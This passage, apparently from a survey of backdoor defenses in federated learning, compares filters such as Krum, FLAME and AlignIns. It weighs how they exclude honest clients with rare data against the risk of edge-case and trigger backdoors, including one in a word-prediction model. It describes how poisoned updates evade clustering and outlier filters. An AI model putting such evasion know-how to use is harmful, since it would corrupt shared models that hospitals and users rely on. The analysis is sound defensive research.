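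Clustering defenses are also sensitive to the number and sizes of the groups that clients form. Suppose there are ten clients: five hospitals that mostly see one disease, three that mostly see another, and two attackers whose updates resemble those of the first group. A filter that always makes two clusters and discards the smaller one would keep the five hospitals and both attackers, and discard the other three hospitals. If all eight hospitals held similar data, the same filter would separate them from the attackers. FLAME requires a cluster of at least six of the ten clients. The five similar hospitals are too few, so any cluster it accepts must include a client from another group, and the attackers' updates are the closest to theirs.

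Defenses can improve on fixed settings by adapting to the data. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* proposes FedTether, which measures how far an update lies from the median in units of the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of clients from that median. This unit grows as clients' data become more uneven, so FedTether should treat fewer honest clients as outliers, but attackers can also move further from the median without being treated as outliers. The paper claims that FedTether stays accurate across attack types and on uneven data, and loses no accuracy when nobody attacks, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it stops a backdoor.

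Retuning each defense for every data split would make the comparison fairer to the defenses but less useful to a server operator. The operator doesn't know the trigger or which clients are malicious, so they can't choose a threshold by measuring the attack success rate or the false positive rate. The relevant result for a defense in use comes from settings that weren't tuned on the split being tested, provided that the benchmark shows how much worse it is than the retuned result.

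### What would make the results comparable

A shared protocol could remove most of these disagreements if it held constant the choices that now vary unnoticed and deliberately varied the ones that matter.

- **Data.** Four splits of known unevenness would be enough to begin with: IID, alpha 0.5 and alpha 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and FEMNIST by writer. Researchers should publish the list of which image went to which client, since two papers can use the same alpha and produce different clients.
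- **Attackers per round.** Each round would contain exactly one or exactly three attackers out of ten, so that an attack's strength doesn't depend on chance in client selection. A further run with random selection could show how much that matters.
- **Attacks.** The minimum is a gradual attack with a fixed patch, a single magnified update and an optimized trigger. A split trigger should come with a control in which the same attackers use the complete trigger.
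- **Server.** Every rule, including FedAvg, would use the same server learning rate and start from the same saved model. A separate run from scratch without attackers would measure the cost in accuracy.
- **Settings.** Researchers would choose thresholds on the IID split, freeze them for the other splits, and report results with retuned thresholds next to these.
- **Scores.** Papers should report the attack success rate at the end, its peak and its lifespan, along with the rate at which an unattacked model gives the attacker's label. Filters also need true and false positive rates, measured without telling the filter how many attackers there are.

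Testing four splits, ten rules and five seeds under seven conditions (no attack, and three attacks, each with one or three attackers) takes 1,400 runs before any retuning. Lian and colleagues ran 875 for their narrower question, so a university group could run this many.

A single ranking could then use each defense's worst result, because an attacker will pick the attack that works. On the two fixed-trigger attacks in BackFed's table, RLR would come first at 11.3 percent, but its model classifies only 27.9 percent of ordinary images correctly. Norm clipping would come second at 48.9 percent, while Krum would be at 75.8 percent and the trimmed mean at 82.6 percent.

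## Which honest clients are excluded, and what that costs

Attack success and average accuracy don't fully measure the harm a filter does, even in a benchmark that holds every setting constant. The harm from wrongly rejecting an honest update depends on whether other clients can supply the same information. *Attack of the Tails* tested this by giving a few honest clients photographs that most clients didn't have.

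### Honest clients with rare planes

The attacker in these tests held photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labeled "truck". CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes. In one test, Wang and colleagues also gave ten honest clients some of the Southwest photographs, correctly labeled "airplane", and counted how often the server accepted each client's updates. Krum never accepted an update from the attacker or from any of the ten honest clients. With 200 clients, choosing one at random each round would have picked one of those ten about once in 20 rounds.

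Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from the ten honest clients with Southwest planes, but only when several of them took part in the same round, which gave each update a near neighbor. That doesn't happen often. If the server picks ten of 200 clients at random, a selected client with Southwest planes will be the only honest one with such images in the round about two thirds of the time.

In another test of what the model failed to learn, Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, about 556 images each, and all of the clients took part in every round. One honest client, Client 0, also had 588 correctly labeled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. No other client had these photographs, and they made up more than half of Client 0's data. The attacker trained on its mislabeled Southwest planes for 50 rounds in a row.

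Krum blocked the backdoor, but it also rejected Client 0's updates, and the model was poor at recognizing the WOW planes in Client 0's data. Without a defense, the model did better on that data but also learned the backdoor. Because Krum uses only one update per round, it also rejected nearly all the other honest clients. This harmed them much less because their data were similar enough for any one of them to represent the rest.

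To measure the gap between clients, Wang and colleagues divided the lowest accuracy on any client's data by the highest:

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

The ratio is 1 when the model is equally accurate for every client. As an invented example, suppose the model classifies 85 percent of ordinary images correctly but only 20 percent of WOW planes. Its accuracy on Client 0's data is then about 52 percent, and the ratio is 0.61. The average over the 90 clients falls by less than 0.4 points, and accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test set doesn't fall because that set contains no WOW planes.

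Defenses that exclude no clients can also have this problem. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the shared model instead of filtering updates, accuracy dropped more on Southwest planes than on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes.

Excluding the clients that Krum rejects can also make the backdoor harder to remove, because their data would correct the model if an attacker got through. Wang and colleagues varied what share of the rare examples honest clients held with correct labels. On all five of their tasks, the attack weakened as that share grew, because honest training on those examples overwrites the backdoor. The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them.

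The selection tests covered only Krum and Multi-Krum, and Krum discards far more updates than most filters do. The tests show that a filter can exclude the same honest clients throughout training, but they did not measure how often newer filters do so.

### What an average false positive rate hides

Suppose 100 honest clients take part in each of 200 rounds, and a filter has a false positive rate of 5 percent. If it wrongly excludes clients at random, each client misses about ten rounds. With the same false positive rate, it could instead exclude the same five clients every round, so that those five never contribute and the other 95 never miss a round.

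Suppose the five are the only hospitals that see a certain disease. If that disease makes up 1 percent of the test set and the model's accuracy on it falls from 80 to 10 percent, main-task accuracy drops by 0.7 points. Ye and colleagues would still count the defense as successful, since they allow a loss of up to 3 points.

Two additional measures would reveal the difference. One is a per-client exclusion rate,

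$$e_k = \frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{t \in T_k} r_{k,t}$$

where $T_k$ is the set of rounds in which client $k$ took part, and $r_{k,t}$ is 1 if the server rejected its update in round $t$ and 0 otherwise. For defenses that reduce a client's weight without rejecting it, $r_{k,t}$ can be the share of its normal weight that it lost.

The other measure is the model's accuracy on held-out examples from honest clients whose exclusion rate is above, say, 50 percent. It should be compared with a run in which the server removes exactly the real attackers. Huang and colleagues note that shared models tend to serve clients worse when they have little data or unusual data, and that part of the accuracy gap shouldn't be attributed to the filter.

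Few studies report either measure. Wang et al. come closest to reporting both, since they count accepted updates and measure accuracy on the rare planes. Ye et al., Abacha et al., and Chen et al. (who designed FedGraph) report detection rates averaged over clients.

#### Filters that keep a record of each client

A filter that judges clients partly by their past behavior could repeat its mistakes. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes such a filter, FedMAST, which scores each update on seven kinds of evidence, some of which track a client's behavior over many rounds.

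One of the scores is a running average of how a client's updates change certain statistical properties of the network's layers. Once a client has taken part often enough, the server leaves out its updates whenever that average is unusually high. The server may reject an honest client round after round if the client's data keep its average high.

FedMAST also compares updates with a history of accepted ones. It adds an accepted client to that history only if the client's suspicion score is no higher than the round's median. A client that looks slightly odd at the start is left out of the history, so it may keep looking odd.

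Over complete 200-round runs, FedMAST averaged an attack success rate of 1.51 percent and a main-task accuracy of 94.84 percent. Neither average shows whether the server excluded the same few honest clients throughout.

#### Average rates and average accuracy

A filter's average false positive rate doesn't even predict the loss of average accuracy well. The table shows Abacha and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a distributed backdoor and alpha 0.5. AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates, and Snowball groups updates by clustering.

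| Defense | Honest clients flagged | Attackers flagged | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | – | – | 90.2% | 46.4% |
| FedSurrogate | 5.2% | 99.5% | 88.1% | 1.7% |
| FLAME | 31.9% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| AlignIns | 42.2% | 35.0% | 87.8% | 1.0% |
| Snowball | 87.6% | 100% | 60.5% | 0.4% |

Snowball kept about two of the 16 honest clients and, as one would expect, lost 30 points of accuracy. But AlignIns flagged more honest clients than FLAME and lost much less accuracy. This is probably partly because FLAME also clips updates and adds noise. AlignIns may also have spread its mistakes more evenly, but we can't tell from the average rates.

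FedGraph's false positive rate rose from 3.00 percent on IID data to 5.00 percent at alpha 0.1, but not steadily. It was 0.67 percent at alpha 100, 1.00 percent at alpha 10 and 2.83 percent at alpha 0.5, all lower than on IID data.

These percentages are based on small counts. With six honest clients and 20 rounds, FedGraph made 120 decisions about honest updates per attack, or 600 over the five attacks. If each rate comes from one run, as seems likely from the figures, the rise from 3 to 5 percent means 30 mistakes instead of 18. The entire increase came from the attack whose trigger is a phrase naming the year, under which mistakes rose from 3 to 18. Under the other four attacks together, they fell from 15 to 12.

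With those 18 mistakes, FedGraph could have excluded each of the six honest clients from three of the 20 rounds, or excluded a single honest client from 18 rounds and the others from none.

In the same paper, FLAME and FreqFed each flagged about half of the honest clients and, on average, less than a quarter of the attackers. With six honest clients and four attackers, removing the flagged clients leaves roughly three of each, so the attackers' share of the average rises from 40 percent to about half. Under four of the five attacks, backdoors succeeded more often with FLAME than with plain averaging.

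### How many flagged clients are attackers

A filter's precision falls as attackers become rarer. With an attacker fraction $a$, a true positive rate TPR and a false positive rate FPR, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot \text{TPR}}{a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-a) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a filter flags 90 percent of attackers and 5 percent of honest clients. If 1 percent of 1,000 clients are malicious, it flags 9 attackers and about 50 honest clients, so only about 15 percent of the flagged clients are malicious. If 30 percent are malicious, it flags 270 attackers and 35 honest clients, so about 89 percent of the flagged clients are malicious. The next table repeats this calculation for attacker fractions that researchers have used or considered realistic.

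| Malicious clients | Source of the figure | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Highest in *Hammer and Anvil* and in FedGraph's main tests | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 30% | Default of Ye and colleagues | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 20% | Default of Abacha and colleagues | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 10% | Default of *FedBAP* | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | Enough for edge-case backdoors, according to Wang and colleagues | 9 | 50 | 15% |
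| 0.1% | Data poisoning in *Back to the Drawing Board* | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.01% | Model poisoning in *Back to the Drawing Board* | 0.09 | 50 | 0.2% |

FedGraph's false positive rate averaged 2.33 percent in its main tests, which is low for this field. If it kept the same rates in a system where 1 percent of clients were malicious, about 29 percent of the clients it flagged would be attackers. Its false positive rate would have to fall below about 0.9 percent for most of the clients it flagged to be attackers.

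#### Which fractions are realistic

*Back to the Drawing Board* argues that most research assumes attackers control far too large a fraction of clients. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 percent of the clients would control 250 million phones. The paper calls even 1 percent impractically high. It takes 0.1 percent as a practical figure for attackers who can only poison data and 0.01 percent for attackers who also control what their clients send.

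At these levels, plain averaging held up fairly well against data poisoning in the paper's tests. Data poisoning by 0.1 percent of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4 to 81.4 percent on FEMNIST and from 86.6 to 85.1 percent on CIFAR-10. Model poisoning by 0.01 percent of clients did more damage, lowering FEMNIST accuracy by ten points to 73.4 percent. With robust rules such as norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings when 1 percent of clients were attackers.

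But the paper mainly concerns untargeted attacks, which have to damage a model on all its inputs, while a backdoor needs to change much less. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoor worked half the time with only 0.01 percent of participants malicious, and Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors with 0.5 to 1 percent of clients malicious. The paper's argument that attackers are rare therefore applies to backdoors too, but a few attackers can still do harm.

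In a small federation, such as a network of 20 hospitals, the malicious fraction can't be 1 percent, because a single compromised hospital is already 5 percent. *Back to the Drawing Board* considers model poisoning unlikely in such networks, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. If that is right, attackers are least likely in the kind of network where excluding one member may remove all the data on a rare disease.

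#### Whether repeated flags help

The server can improve precision by acting only on repeated flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and the server bans a client only after the filter flags it in at least three of five rounds. If the filter's mistakes are independent from round to round, about one of the 990 honest clients is banned by chance, along with nearly all ten attackers, so about 90 percent of the banned clients are malicious.

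If the mistakes fall on the same 50 honest clients each time, repetition doesn't help, because all 50 are banned and precision stays at about 17 percent. Real filters probably lie somewhere in between. If a filter wrongly flags a client 70 percent of the time, that client fails the three-in-five test about 84 percent of the time. The operator of a server that keeps a record of each client therefore needs to know how concentrated the filter's mistakes are on particular clients before acting on that record.

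### How many attackers the server should expect

Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all rely on the server's estimate $\hat f$ of $f$. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens under untargeted attacks when $\hat f$ is wrong.

Underestimating the number of attackers can be disastrous. If the server expects one and there are two, a trimmed mean may remove only one of their extreme values, and the other can shift the average by any amount.

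Overestimating has a smaller cost that no rule can avoid. For any rule with a guarantee against $\hat f$ attackers, the worst-case squared error, as a multiple of the variance between honest updates, is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the true number of attackers. The best rules come within a constant factor of this bound. With 20 clients and no attackers, it is 0.11 if the server expects two attackers and 0.67 if it expects eight.

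To see where this error comes from, suppose all 20 clients are honest, 18 send 0 for some parameter, and two send 1. A rule that guarantees protection against two attackers must allow for the possibility that these two are malicious. The other 18 agree exactly, so the guarantee permits no deviation from them, and the rule must output 0. The true average is 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01. The variance of the updates is 0.09, and dividing the error by the variance gives about 0.11, which matches the formula.

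The two minority clients therefore lose all their influence on that parameter, although nobody attacked. With $\hat f = 8$, a group of eight honest clients out of 20 can lose its influence in the same way. The server's estimate of $f$ therefore also determines how large an honest minority the server can exclude.

If 1 percent of a large population is malicious and the server picks 25 clients per round, 78 percent of rounds contain no attacker and 97 percent contain at most one. Removing one client per round is therefore enough in nearly every round. But in 78 percent of rounds the server removes an honest client, so even with a perfect ranking, at most 22 percent of the clients it removes are malicious. If the ranking instead always puts the same unusual client last, the server removes that client every time it takes part, whether or not the round contains an attacker.

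A wrong estimate of the number of attackers, $f$, can also let attackers in while shutting honest clients out. Bulyan, which combines selection with trimming, requires $n \ge 4f + 3$, so with 20 clients it can handle at most four attackers. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that beyond this limit the attack success rate rises sharply and accuracy drops sharply, because Bulyan often excludes honest updates.

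### Lost accuracy for a few or a backdoor for everyone

The argument for strict filtering is that every client receives the shared model, so a backdoor with a pixel trigger puts all of them at risk, including the ones the filter would have excluded. An excluded hospital can also recover some of its lost accuracy by fine-tuning the shared model on its own patients, whereas ordinary fine-tuning did nothing to remove the backdoors in Qin and colleagues' tests.

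The argument against excluding clients is that the harm to honest ones is certain, while an attack may never come. On an uneven split of CIFAR-10 over 1,000 clients, *Back to the Drawing Board* lists accuracy of 86.6 percent for plain averaging, 86.2 percent for Multi-Krum, 81.1 percent for Bulyan and 46.9 percent for Krum. Multi-Krum's average drop in accuracy is small, but as the WOW planes show, a small average drop can hide a large one for a few clients. An excluded client also does the work of training without getting its data into the model. Huang and colleagues warn that clients lose the incentive to take part when a system doesn't credit their contributions fairly, and if a hospital leaves, its data is no longer available for training.

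Edge-case backdoors complicate the choice because strict and lax filtering can both harm the same people. Strict filtering keeps the model from learning to recognize the rare planes, but without it the model may learn to classify them as trucks. Wang and colleagues point out that such failures mainly affect small groups of users, such as people whose handwriting or dress is uncommon in the training data.

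For other backdoors, the choice depends largely on how likely an attack is. Suppose a strict filter excludes the only three hospitals that see a certain disease, and the model's accuracy on the 200 patients a year who have it falls from 80 to 30 percent. The filter then causes 100 more wrong diagnoses a year. Suppose also that an attacker would present 1,000 triggered scans a year, and that the backdoor would work on 90 percent of them without the filter and on none with it. The filter then prevents 900 wrong results in a year with an attack, so it does more good than harm only if the yearly chance of an attack is above about 11 percent.

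These numbers are invented, and a real operator would have to guess most of them. Softer penalties lower the threshold because they make a wrong flag less harmful. FedSurrogate, for example, replaces only the suspicious layers of an update. A limit on update size excludes nobody and did not reduce accuracy in the *Back to the Drawing Board* comparison, but it stops fewer backdoors.

An operator can also check flagged clients before excluding them. In a network of 50 hospitals, a 5 percent false positive rate means calling two or three honest hospitals. For a keyboard with a billion users, the same rate would flag 50 million honest users, too many to check by hand, so the operator would have to either exclude them automatically or use a defense that doesn't need to identify suspicious clients.
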